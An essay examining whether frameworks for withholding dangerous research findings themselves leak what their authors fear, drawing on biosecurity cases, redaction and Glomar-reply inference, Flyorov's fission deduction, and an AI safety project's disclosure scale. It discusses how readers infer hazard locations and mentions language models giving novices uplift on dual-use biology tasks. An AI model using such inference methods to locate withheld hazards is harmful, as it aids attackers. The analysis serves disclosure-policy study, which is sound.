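# Recursive dual-use: whether a framework for deciding what to disclose reveals what its authors consider too dangerous

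## The problem and the terms it needs

Some knowledge can be used both to protect people and to harm them. A study of how a virus evades a vaccine, for example, could help someone develop the next vaccine or cause an outbreak. Researchers, journals, funders and governments that handle such knowledge sometimes write frameworks for deciding what to publish, what to share with a few people and what to withhold. Recursive dual-use is the claim that these frameworks are themselves knowledge of this kind, because readers can learn from them what their authors consider too dangerous to release. If the claim is right, access to the frameworks may need to be restricted too.

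A case study in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) illustrates most of the difficulty. In 2013, a research group believed it had found a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison on both US and international control lists. The group asked a journal to let it publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, since the sequence would make the poison easier for a bad actor to obtain. The journal agreed and explained in print that "no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the new toxin. A reader who saw only that decision and the reason for it would know, even without the sequence, that the group held a toxin no existing treatment could stop.

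The stated reason for withholding the sequence revealed little, because the papers themselves reported that the known antitoxins failed. It was also wrong, as other laboratories found when they received strains of the organism and tested them. The sequence was less unusual than the papers had claimed, and the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised the toxin. A poisoner who trusted the journal would have wrongly believed that no known antitoxin worked. Meanwhile, the missing sequence had kept most other research groups from working on a treatment.

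A published scoring rule makes this kind of inference more precise. Failure-First, a small AI safety research project, rates its findings on a twelve-point scale of disclosure risk and withholds those that score ten or more. If the project announced that it was withholding a finding under this rule, readers could infer that the finding's score was within two points of the maximum.

### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

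Security officials first worried about dual-use technologies and materials, which they could stop at a border or lock in a laboratory store. Concern later shifted to scientific research itself. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) illustrates this shift with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, an influential US report from 2004.

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives a careful definition of the resulting quandary. An agent faces a dual-use problem when:

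- some project or policy is likely to create scientific knowledge or to spread knowledge that already exists;
- people could put that knowledge to both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses; and
- the risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

Only the middle condition describes the knowledge, so dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both protective or beneficial ends and harmful ones. Even a street map meets that definition. The condition about seriousness mostly determines which cases qualify, and it matters for disclosure frameworks too. Showing that a framework could help an attacker enough to worry its authors is much harder than showing that it could help a little.

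Douglas's definition of a dual-use problem covers general policies as well as single projects, and his examples include censorship of journals and government classification. A government deciding whether to adopt a disclosure framework can therefore face a dual-use problem. But the definition concerns scientific knowledge, and a list of an editor's worries is not obviously scientific, so the recursive claim needs the wider sense of "dual-use".

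Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues the harms but does not weigh them against the benefits. His catalogue includes harms that nobody intends, such as a football score that spoils a recorded match. The frameworks discussed here mostly deal with intentional harm by an adversary, meaning a reader who wants to use the withheld information for harm and who reasons from everything that is public.

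Bostrom also separates data hazards, such as a pathogen's genome or the blueprint of a bomb, from idea hazards, such as the bare idea that fission could drive a bomb. For a developer with the right preparation, the idea may be enough guidance. Publication rules can easily leave out a genome, but ideas are harder to keep out because the rules have to describe in general terms what they exclude. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public, which he calls an attention hazard.

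Here, a leak is a change in what the adversary can reasonably believe about the hazards, caused by the framework or its application. The new belief need not be true, so the journal's mistaken reason would have been a leak if the papers had not already made the same claim.

### Criteria, procedure and application

A disclosure framework is a written scheme for deciding what to publish, restrict or withhold. Its parts reveal sensitive information in different ways, as the example of a local newspaper's letters page shows.

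Suppose a newspaper refuses to print any letter that gives out a private address or accuses a named person of a crime. These rules are its criteria, the part of a framework that defines which features make information too dangerous to publish. The deputy editor reads every letter, a colleague rereads any she wants to reject, and the writer may appeal to the editor. These steps are the procedure, which covers who decides, in what order, and how decisions are reviewed and appealed. An application is a decision on one particular piece of information, such as the deputy's rejection of a letter about the mayor.

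The newspaper's readers learn nothing about the mayor from the procedure. The criteria show them what the editors are afraid to print, though most readers could have guessed it. Readers who hear about Tuesday's rejection but don't know the criteria can't rule out that the letter was just dull. Readers who know about both can infer that the letter probably gave the mayor's address or accused him of a crime, and people in the town will have an opinion about which.

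In biology, the criteria, the procedure and an application have all been public at the same time. The US government's 2014 policy on dual-use research had public criteria. It covered seven kinds of experiment when they used an organism from a subset of the federal list of dangerous agents. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had earlier reviewed two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Its review was a procedure, and its recommendation against publication was an application that the whole field heard about.

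The same board also wrote a much looser criterion. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017) records that the board defined dual-use research of concern as research whose products "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to health, agriculture or security, among other things. An adversary learns nothing from this definition. The list of seven experiments is more specific, which makes it more useful both to an adversary and to a laboratory trying to find out whether the policy covers its work. Precision has another drawback, because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, it is easy to imagine hazardous work that falls outside the list.

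### Why people write frameworks at all

A group could avoid this problem by not writing down its rules for disclosure. According to Failure-First, AI safety researchers have mostly relied on unwritten norms about what to publish. The project criticizes such norms as "invisible, inconsistent, and non-auditable".

Decisions about the same research are hard to keep consistent when so many people make them. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) lists individual scientists, their institutions, professional societies and publishers as decision-makers. Opinions differed widely over a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice. The result raised the fear that somebody might do the same with smallpox. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought it safer to publish, partly because another group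 might otherwise create something dangerous by accident. Some critics thought the paper should never have appeared. Scientists at the researchers' own institution thought the result predictable and the experiment a mistake, while other experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. A written framework would not have settled this, but it would at least have required those who disagreed to state which consideration they weighed differently.

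Accountability is another concern, because without a stated rule outsiders find it hard to tell caution from self-interest. Around the time of the mousepox dispute, stories circulated of researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a worrying result and told nobody. If the stories are true, those decisions may have been good, but no outsider can tell. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he cites Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to secrets is the main source of their power. The botulinum case attracted a similar suspicion. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the later tests that called it unethical to hold back research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

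Newcomers also need guidance, because they can't follow a norm they don't know about. Their incentives mostly push them toward disclosure. Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require researchers to release their data and that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. They also note that few procedures or tools exist for handling hazardous information.

These reasons do not all require the same degree of openness. Reviewers can be consistent, and newcomers can learn the rules, if the framework circulates only inside the institution. The reason to publish it is accountability to outsiders, though it is an open question which part they need to see.

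### Three questions for hazardous information

Lewis and colleagues propose three questions for anyone handling hazardous biological information. They think the usual debate between openness and secrecy misdescribes the problem. No clear line separates information that could only do harm from information that is safe to spread, and how dangerous a fact is depends partly on who might use it.

They first ask whether researchers can anticipate the hazard before doing the work. Deciding then is easier than deciding what to do with a finished manuscript. By that point, a public dispute over release would draw attention to the finding and show bad actors which approaches the experts fear.

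The second question is how much the information would help good actors and bad ones. The paper offers several rules of thumb for judging this. Information is high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. If an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the one that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to release. Information that can substitute for another resource an attacker lacks deserves particular care. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it or soon will. It may do more harm if they are numerous and unskilled, because many of them might never discover it alone.

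The last question is how to disclose the information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Options include verifying who gets access and declining to spell out a misuse that readers might not think of themselves.

These questions are published criteria, but an adversary would learn very little from them, since anyone planning an attack already knows that the missing piece is the valuable one. The authors come closer to revealing something useful to an adversary when they apply the questions to cases. They judge that the worst outcome from the botulinum sequence would be a new weapon of terror, so the balance may favour at least limited disclosure, whereas the mousepox work points towards vaccine-resistant smallpox, so disclosing it needs a stronger justification. This puts an expert ranking of dangers in print, though most readers could have produced it unaided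 because the danger of smallpox is well known.

### The statement of the recursion

Lewis and colleagues worry about what an attacker learns from a dispute over one paper. In *Who guards the guardians*, an undated blog post that cites project documents from 12 to 19 March 2026, Failure-First extends this worry to the framework behind disclosure decisions. It says the deepest limit of its own approach is that "a framework for managing dual-use risk is itself dual-use knowledge". Its one-sentence argument is that anyone who understands how the project makes disclosure decisions has information about what the project considers too dangerous to disclose. Failure-First says this recursion "does not have a clean resolution" and that people can only manage it by being transparent about the framework and honest about its limits.

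This blog post has not been peer reviewed, and Failure-First's about page lists only one paper, still in preparation for a 2026 conference. The project acknowledges that it assesses itself and has limited external review, and it gives itself 9 out of 21 points on its own independence scale. Failure-First's *The D-Score* acknowledges that the project's scoring scheme has not been validated outside the project's own material. The post is useful as a clear statement of the claim, but it provides little evidence that the claim is true.

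A reader learns directly from a framework only that its authors fear findings of a certain kind. The reader learns about real dangers only as far as those fears are well founded, and in the botulinum case they were not. The word "recursion" also implies a regress. If a framework is dual-use, somebody has to decide whether to publish it, and a written rule for that decision would be another framework, open to the same suspicion. The post does not follow the regress beyond its first step, and the later steps look fairly harmless because an adversary would learn little about toxins from a rule about when to publish rules.

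Failure-First publishes its disclosure framework despite the danger of doing so, because outsiders cannot review or improve unwritten judgement. It also publishes the general pattern of a weakness but keeps the working details in a private repository. According to the post, this separation is not always clean, because even an outline of a finding can show an adversary where to concentrate.

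## What readers infer from a rule, a refusal, a redaction or a silence

An adversary who learns where to concentrate has learned the location of a hazard. A framework, or a decision under it, can also leak that a hazard exists, how it ranks against others, where the authors have set their threshold, and what they have overlooked. A household in the week before a child's birthday offers harmless examples of all five:

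- Existence: the parents forbid anyone to search the house before Saturday, so the children know that there are presents in it.
- Location: the parents start locking the garage, which they have never done before.
- Ranking: a child finds out that one present is on top of a wardrobe and another is in a padlocked trunk, and assumes that the trunk holds the better one.
- Threshold: the parents look into any purchase over £5 on the family's account, so a child who knows the rule can spend £4.99 without anyone asking.
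- Oversight: a note on the fridge forbids biscuits, crisps and chocolate before dinner but doesn't mention ice cream.

A reader can often learn a threshold or find an oversight from the criteria alone. Seeing the criteria applied more often reveals that a hazard exists or where it is, because each decision concerns one particular thing. An oversight is harder to exploit than it looks. For example, a child reading a note that fails to forbid ice cream still has to think of ice cream unaided, and learns from the note only that nobody has forbidden it.

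### Attention, publicity and combination

Location and ranking save an adversary time. Bostrom points out in his account of attention hazards that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary who wants the most effective one has a vast search ahead. Drawing attention to a few potent options shortens that search. For example, if a country's experts mostly discuss defence against viral attack, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

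It follows, as Bostrom also notes, that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Good criteria for withholding information have to focus on those weaknesses, so they can help an attacker too. The danger is smaller when the attacker already has a shortlist of weaknesses.

Bostrom argues that hiding an idea can also signal its value. An adversary who notices the attempt, and trusts the judgement of whoever made it, may put more effort into exploring the idea. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he describes as rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, tried to ban it.

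*Spycatcher* is a better example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something attracts publicity, so more people see it. Withholding a text can leak information to a single attentive reader without any publicity, even if the text is never released. An editor who quietly turns down a paper may avoid the Streisand effect, but the paper's author still learns something from the refusal.

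In mosaic inference, a reader combines several pieces of information, each harmless alone, to work out something secret. American officials use this possibility as a reason for secrecy. Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but FOIA Advisor's *Q&A* explains that a "mosaic" or "compilation" theory can protect unclassified records that are sensitive when combined.

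According to a reader's comment under Techdirt's *Careful What You Redact*, somebody used Swedish transparency law to request drafts of ACTA, an anti-counterfeiting treaty then being negotiated in secret. Officials released pages with all the text blacked out but left the document number in the header. Readers could use that number to confirm that a previously leaked draft from an unknown source was genuine.

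In a mosaic, the reader draws inferences from pieces of disclosed information, whereas the leaks that matter for disclosure frameworks come from a decision to withhold. Redacted documents often involve both kinds of inference. Officials who fear a mosaic remove pieces that are harmless on their own, and readers can then see which pieces they removed.

### A blacked-out public law

In *The Redactor's Dilemma*, Sanchez (2009) describes documents about tracking mobile phones that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained under FOIA. One was a template from Nevada for asking a judge to approve tracking. In a footnote, an official had blacked out the legal definition of "basic subscriber information" but left the citation to the public statute legible, so Sanchez could look up the missing words. They covered a subscriber's number or identity, "including any temporarily assigned network address".

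At first Sanchez was irritated that anyone would treat a published law as secret. Then he realised that he had learned something from the redaction. A code beside it showed that the officials were protecting an investigative technique, so the technique presumably relied on the redacted clause. He admits that this was a modest discovery, because he had already expected investigators to use it.

He calls the general problem the redactor's dilemma. Suppose an official has to hide how a technique works. Removing the paragraph that describes it may not be enough, because a reader who knows some law and some telephone engineering could reconstruct it from innocuous details elsewhere in the document. So the official removes those details too. But they aren't secret, and a reader who finds them somewhere else learns which few of the document's hundreds of facts together reveal the technique. The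 reader might have skimmed past them if the official had left them in.

Redacted information is easier to recover when several officials censor similar documents, because each has to guess which details a reader might combine, and they guess differently. Sanchez compared the Nevada template with a similar one from California, then compared two Californian documents whose handwritten markings suggested different reviewers. He could read in one document what a reviewer had blacked out in another. The sensitive point seemed to be that investigators received data about which cell tower a phone was using throughout a call, not just at its start.

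Sanchez then tried to work out why this might matter. A single tower reading places a phone within a few city blocks at best. Because this is so imprecise, investigators could get the data by certifying that it was relevant to an investigation, while precise tracking had much stricter rules. But a phone that switches from one tower to another must be near the border between their areas, and a few such switches give a rough speed and direction. Sanchez concluded that investigators were probably getting fairly good locations under the looser rules, and that they might have been misleading judges about how precise the data was.

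Sanchez called this inference "a bit speculative". One commenter on his post argued that the network bases each switch on signal strength, so the switch adds nothing for an investigator who already has the signal data. Sanchez had assumed that investigators lacked this data. In an addendum, he noted that he had forgotten earlier reporting that agents used tower data to get close to a phone, then located it with equipment in a van. So part of what he had inferred from the redactions was already in print.

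A commenter at Techdirt rejected the whole method of drawing inferences from redactions. He said that a junior employee blacks out anything that might cause trouble, and a senior one adds more but rarely restores anything. A black box may therefore reflect only caution or a misunderstanding. Sanchez replied that his inference was narrow and that everyone already knew investigators tracked phones.

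The objection weakens the inference from the Nevada footnote, where one confused official is enough to explain the redaction. It weakens the inference from comparing documents less. If two reviewers hide the same innocuous point in different documents, carelessness is a less likely explanation, though both may have been following the same overcautious instructions.

### Two copies of one memo

Differently redacted copies of a document can together reveal its full text. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Problem of Redaction*, gives an example from his research on the history of nuclear secrecy. In 2008 and again in 2010, he sent the US Department of Energy a request about decisions to declassify fusion research, and each time he received the same memo from November 1970. In one copy, a reviewer had released the upper of two excerpts and blacked out the lower one. In the other, the upper excerpt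 was missing and the lower one was legible, so the two copies together gave him the full text.

The memo concerned classification guidance based on numerical limits. The excerpts came from classification guides, which tell officials what is secret and at what level, and which can be secret themselves. The department had therefore released, in two parts, some of the criteria its predecessor had used to decide what to release.

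Wellerstein doesn't think anyone necessarily made a mistake. Two reviewers can read the same guide differently, and he suspects both excerpts were borderline. He says the requests were made at about the same time, but two years is long enough for the guidance to have changed. A general relaxation would explain why one excerpt became public in 2010 but not why the other became secret, so individual discretion remains the likelier cause.

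The American system produces many differently redacted copies of the same document, because several agencies may hold copies and each sends its own to its own reviewers. Chuck Hansen, who collected records on nuclear weapons, stapled such copies together to compare them page by page, and for some documents he had five or more versions of each page. Wellerstein also cites a paragraph, found by the National Security Archive, that reviewers judged safe in 2001, secret in 2003, safe in 2007 and secret again in 2012. By 2012, anyone who had kept an earlier unredacted copy could read the paragraph and see that an official still thought it sensitive.

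Even a single redacted copy shows how long the missing passage is and what surrounds it, and a preposition left visible may show whether the missing word is singular or plural. But Wellerstein warns that the hidden text is often an anticlimax. Readers who judge a secret's importance by how much text is blacked out will probably overrate many secrets.

### The missing fission papers

Readers can also learn from silence if they know what they would normally hear. The best-known example involves the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Soviet research on fission stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov could not persuade his colleagues or government officials to restart it.

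Flyorov then noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that there must be a secret project, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own. Western physicists had been voluntarily withholding their fission research from publication since about 1940.

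The silence was good evidence because fission had been such an active subject, but it was not conclusive. Soviet work on nuclear physics had stopped because most of the physicists had moved to other war work, and the same could have happened in America. Flyorov's inference was sound, but he already believed the research was urgent, which may have made it easy for him to set aside this more ordinary explanation.

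His inference may have contributed little to the Soviet bomb. The review says it is unclear whether the letter would have made any difference by itself. Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report, a British committee's finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a spy's copy reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought his British agents' information was so good that it might be a trap.

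Reports of German work on a bomb then arrived by another route. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to set up a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway's explanation of that decision credits the intelligence and leaves out Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to secret reports. The physicists' part is a sensitive subject in Russia. Holloway wrote in 1996, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, that people there had argued bitterly for years over how much credit the scientists and the spies each deserved.

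Soviet scientists had also thought of military uses without the silence to prompt them. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the defence commissar to organise work on them more than a year before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. He based his case on recent research papers, most of which had appeared abroad. Western physicists would therefore have revealed something whether they published or not. A Soviet reader could learn from their papers how a chain reaction might work, but could infer from the absence of papers only that somebody was probably trying to build something with it.

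### Neither confirm nor deny

Flyorov could interpret the silence because it followed a period of open publication. A refusal is uninformative only if it is the same whether or not there is anything to hide, and governments have developed a standard reply to try to achieve this.

In an ordinary refusal of a FOIA request, a US agency searches for the records, withholds them and names the legal exemption that allows it to do so. The requester learns that the records exist. Sometimes the agency wants to conceal even that, so it refuses to confirm or deny that they exist. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, which helps to resolve FOIA disputes, traces this response to a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The CIA used the ship in 1974 to try to recover a sunken Soviet submarine, under the cover story that it would mine the ocean floor.

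In 1975, after a burglary exposed the operation and newspapers reported it, a journalist requested records about it. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, but added that "hypothetically, if such information were to exist, the subject matter would be classified". Such answers have been called Glomar replies ever since. The original reply did little to keep the secret, since anyone who read the papers knew about the ship, but it let the CIA avoid officially acknowledging the operation.

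An agency that gives a Glomar reply ordinarily doesn't search for the records. This matters because an official who hasn't looked can't base the answer on what is there.

The Glomar reply also has to go to people who ask about records that don't exist. Suppose an agency holds secret records on 10 of 100 subjects, and a requester knows this but doesn't know which 10. If the agency gives a Glomar reply only about those 10 and says "no records" about the other 90, every Glomar reply confirms that records exist. If it also gives the reply about 45 of the other 90, a requester who receives one should put the chance that records exist at 10 in 55, or about 18 per cent. If it gives the reply about all 100, the chance stays at 10 per cent, as it was before the requester asked. The requester could also have predicted the reply under this last policy, which makes it a simulatable rule.

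British law also lets authorities neither confirm nor deny that they hold information. In *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in the UK, quotes a tribunal's remark that if authorities could not use this reply when they held nothing, "there would be little point in it". Another tribunal pointed out that one honest denial can undermine later refusals to confirm or deny, because the next requester will notice the lack of a denial. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) similarly warns that if an authority first says it holds nothing and later neither confirms nor denies, people may assume it has since acquired the information.

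A denial can reveal as much as a confirmation. Someone asked the UK's Ministry of Defence for a list of certain advanced weapons it might have. A tribunal upheld the ministry's refusal to confirm or deny having them, partly because an enemy who learned that Britain lacked them would know it needed no countermeasures.

Confirming or denying that information exists can also reveal how a government ranks its concerns. In a case about climate change, the Cabinet Office argued that confirming or denying whether it held the requested information would let readers infer how much importance the government gave to climate change in its national security strategy. A hostile reader could use this to help identify the strategy's weaknesses. The Information Commissioner accepted the argument, although the reply also kept British voters from learning whether the government had considered climate change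 as a security matter at all. The Commissioner acknowledged a strong public interest in knowing this.

How much an answer reveals also depends on how narrow the question is. The ICO contrasts a request for all complaints about banks over six months with a request for last month's complaints about one branch of one bank. Confirming that such complaints exist is unlikely to reveal anything damaging in the first case, but in the second it could harm the branch even if nobody has read the complaints.

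Authorities can often say in advance when they will neither confirm nor deny holding information. The ICO recommends publishing a policy that explains this, because a policy helps officials to answer consistently. The CIA lists ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records. According to the Office of Government Information Services, they include covert relationships, the names and salaries of staff, and the agency's budget. An adversary gains little from this published criterion for secrecy, because anyone would expect an intelligence service to protect these things.

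An outsider can review such a refusal without learning the secret. The National Archives' *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* concerns a request to the Home Office. Answering it would have revealed whether a particular site housed asylum seekers. The Commissioner thought he could decide whether the refusal was lawful without knowing whether the Home Office held the information. He could ask what confirming that it did would reveal and whether that would endanger anyone, since neither question depends on the true answer.

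A Glomar reply does little against a reader who has other sources. In another British case, former police officers had already talked in a BBC documentary about the use of agents to infiltrate a far-right party. The police still refused to confirm or deny holding information. A tribunal agreed that official confirmation would give people a firmer basis for their inferences than a television programme, but the programme may be enough for an adversary.

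### The inferences that leave no record

These cases show that a careful reader can learn from a withheld passage or a missing paper, but not how often this happens, because people forget the inferences that turned out to be wrong. Historians retell Flyorov's story because there really was a secret project. Nobody has a list of the scientists who noticed a gap in a journal, suspected a weapon and were wrong. Beria's suspicion of the MAUD report is a rare recorded mistake of this kind, and it survives because historians have studied the Soviet bomb so much.

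The record is also biased in the other direction, because an adversary who learned something useful from a redaction would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Sanchez and Wellerstein published what they had worked out because they were writing about secrecy. The published cases therefore come mostly from readers who meant no harm. All of them concern government secrets rather than a framework for publishing research.

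Counting attempts would help, but even the number of refusals is uncertain. US agencies must publish yearly statistics on how they handle FOIA requests, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that agencies have generally left out how often they neither confirm nor deny that records exist.

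## The argument that a disclosure framework leaks, premise by premise

Since the recorded leaks all come from government secrecy, the claim that a framework for publishing research leaks in a similar way rests mainly on argument. Failure-First gives the argument in one sentence, but it is easier to test as four premises:

1. The authors of a framework know something about the hazards that the adversary does not.
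2. Their criteria depend on that knowledge.
3. A reader can reason back from the criteria to the hazards.
4. What readers learn in this way helps the adversary more than it helps defenders.

The first three premises imply that the framework leaks. The last makes the leak a reason to restrict access, so someone who rejects that premise can accept that frameworks leak and still want to publish them. Each premise can be more or less true, and an invented example shows how much the degree matters.

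### Sixty-four research directions

Suppose research in some field could take 64 directions, and exactly one of them leads to something dangerous. The adversary doesn't know which, so each has a 1 in 64 chance of being the dangerous one. If the adversary tries them one at a time and recognises the dangerous one on reaching it, finding it takes 32.5 tries on average.

A laboratory that has studied the question then publishes its criteria for withholding work, and 8 of the 64 directions fit them. The laboratory is right 90 per cent of the time, so there is a 90 per cent chance that the dangerous direction is among the 8. Each of the 8 now has an 11.25 per cent chance of being the dangerous one (90 divided by 8), and each of the other 56 has a chance of about 0.2 per cent.

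A sensible adversary will try the listed directions first. If the dangerous direction is on the list, finding it takes 4.5 tries on average. If it isn't, the adversary wastes 8 tries and needs another 28.5 on average, for a total of 36.5. The overall average is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 36.5, or 7.7 tries. The criteria therefore shorten the search by about three quarters, even though they don't identify the dangerous direction.

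The result changes with how often the authors are right and with what the adversary already knew:

| What the adversary knows | Chance of success on the first try | Chance within eight tries | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that one of the 64 is dangerous | 1.6% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| A list of 8 that is right 90% of the time | 11.25% | 90% | 7.7 |
| A list of 8 that is right 50% of the time | 6.25% | 50% | 20.5 |
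| A list of 8 that is right 12.5% of the time | 1.6% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| That the dangerous one is among a certain 16 | 6.25% | 50% | 8.5 |
| The same, plus a list of 8 of those 16 that is right 90% of the time | 11.25% | 90% | 5.3 |

A list that is right 12.5 per cent of the time doesn't help the adversary, because choosing 8 of the 64 directions at random would work equally well. The list also doesn't help an adversary who already knew the class of research it describes. If the adversary had already narrowed the search to 16 directions, the list saves only 3.2 tries, compared with 24.8 for an adversary searching all 64.

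The example assumes that every try takes the same time and resources and that the adversary can keep trying. In biology a single try might take years, so the chance of success within a few tries probably matters more than the average length of the search.

### What the authors know that others don't

In an established field, the adversary may already know everything the criteria would reveal. In July 2026 the White House approved a new policy on dangerous biological research, replacing one from 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out that most of the seven categories of experiment the policy bans had appeared in the 2004 report *Biotechnology Research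 in an Age of Terrorism*. He also praises a footnote on mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, but scientists had already warned about those in *Science*. An adversary who had kept up with the literature would have learned little from the new policy.

However, an adversary may not have read the literature, or may have missed what was important in it. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reproduces an April 1999 message about chemical and biological weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader. He admitted that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern. The next month, after studying Western biomedical books that had been available all along, he and a colleague started a small weapons programme.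 This is one man's account, and he was reacting to public worry in general, not to a disclosure framework, but it shows that an adversary can be unaware of something experts consider obvious.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without publication, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. Highly capable attackers probably would have, and the least capable couldn't use it anyway. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but not discover it.

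A framework's criteria would probably help few people or states. They give a reader a hint about where to look but no instructions, so they help only those who can already do the research but lack the judgement to choose a direction unaided. A trained scientist who is new to the field might qualify, as might a state that is just starting a weapons programme. Language models could change who belongs in this group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that the models let people with limited biological training match or beat experts on computer-based tasks. More people may therefore be able to follow up a hint, though some of them could also use the models to do without it.

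Researchers disagree about whether a framework is excused if its contents are already public. Lewis and colleagues would say that it mostly is, since they count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to what is widely available. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard both this consideration and the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The existing literature clearly matters for estimating what one framework reveals. But if ten laboratories each published a list of what they consider too dangerous, each could excuse its own list by pointing to the other nine.

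### Whether the criteria depend on that knowledge

Authors can write criteria without drawing on anything secret. Failure-First's scale, for example, scores a finding on how specific it is, how easily others could reproduce it, how many systems it affects and whether a defence exists. Someone could think of those four headings without knowing of any weakness, so this premise is doubtful for the framework whose authors raised the problem.

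The new US policy is more general than its predecessors. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new policy focuses on the potential consequences of the research. Each entry on a list of pathogens records a judgement about one organism, but an outsider could have named most of the consequences that worry a government.

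According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling suggested a similar separation. They favoured sharing the broad insights from risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numerical values for trusted technical bodies. They thought the numbers were more sensitive than the structure of a model and less useful to people working on a different problem. But they also favoured withholding some parts of the structure, which suggests they didn't consider it entirely safe to share.

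Reviewers disagree about what general criteria cover, so an institution that wants consistent decisions will have to add examples, thresholds or lists. The people who choose these will draw on what they privately know. If the institution adds nothing, that knowledge affects individual decisions instead. Wain-Hobson notes that the 2026 policy leaves its grey areas to case-by-case oversight, which may make the policy's text less revealing and the decisions more so.

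Revisions can also depend on private knowledge, even if every category is general. Suppose an institute adds a category to its criteria in a year when nobody has published anything new on the subject. A reader who compares the two editions can infer that the institute has learned something, and roughly when. The new category will also attract more of the adversary's attention than the others. The institute may have had another reason for the change, such as a request from its lawyers, so the inference is weaker than it looks.

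### Reasoning back from the criteria

Criteria usually describe kinds of research, and one kind can include thousands of papers. A reader who knows what kind the authors fear still has to find the dangerous case. Lewis and colleagues mention an inference Japan drew from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that prohibited biological warfare. Japan concluded from this public rejection that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and was inspired to develop its own. The treaty revealed the perceived value of a whole class of weapons, but not the most promising organism or method.

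A language model can make the rest of the search much easier. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used one to apply published oversight categories to biology papers posted on bioRxiv before peer review. They wanted to measure how much dual-use content bioRxiv carries, not to test whether the categories leak. But their method resembles how a reader would get from general criteria to particular pieces of research.

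The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword, using terms from the 2024 US policy and from a control list kept by the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate their export controls. This left 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. They gave the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five were the researchers' own, meant to detect excessive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the categories in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

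The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If the other 1,361 filtered papers were similar, the total would be about 550, or 1 per cent of the papers collected, but the 1,000 were the most recent papers, not a random sample. As a check, the researchers also scored 500 papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 from another server that carries little biology. Both groups scored close to zero on average, so the scoring separated relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

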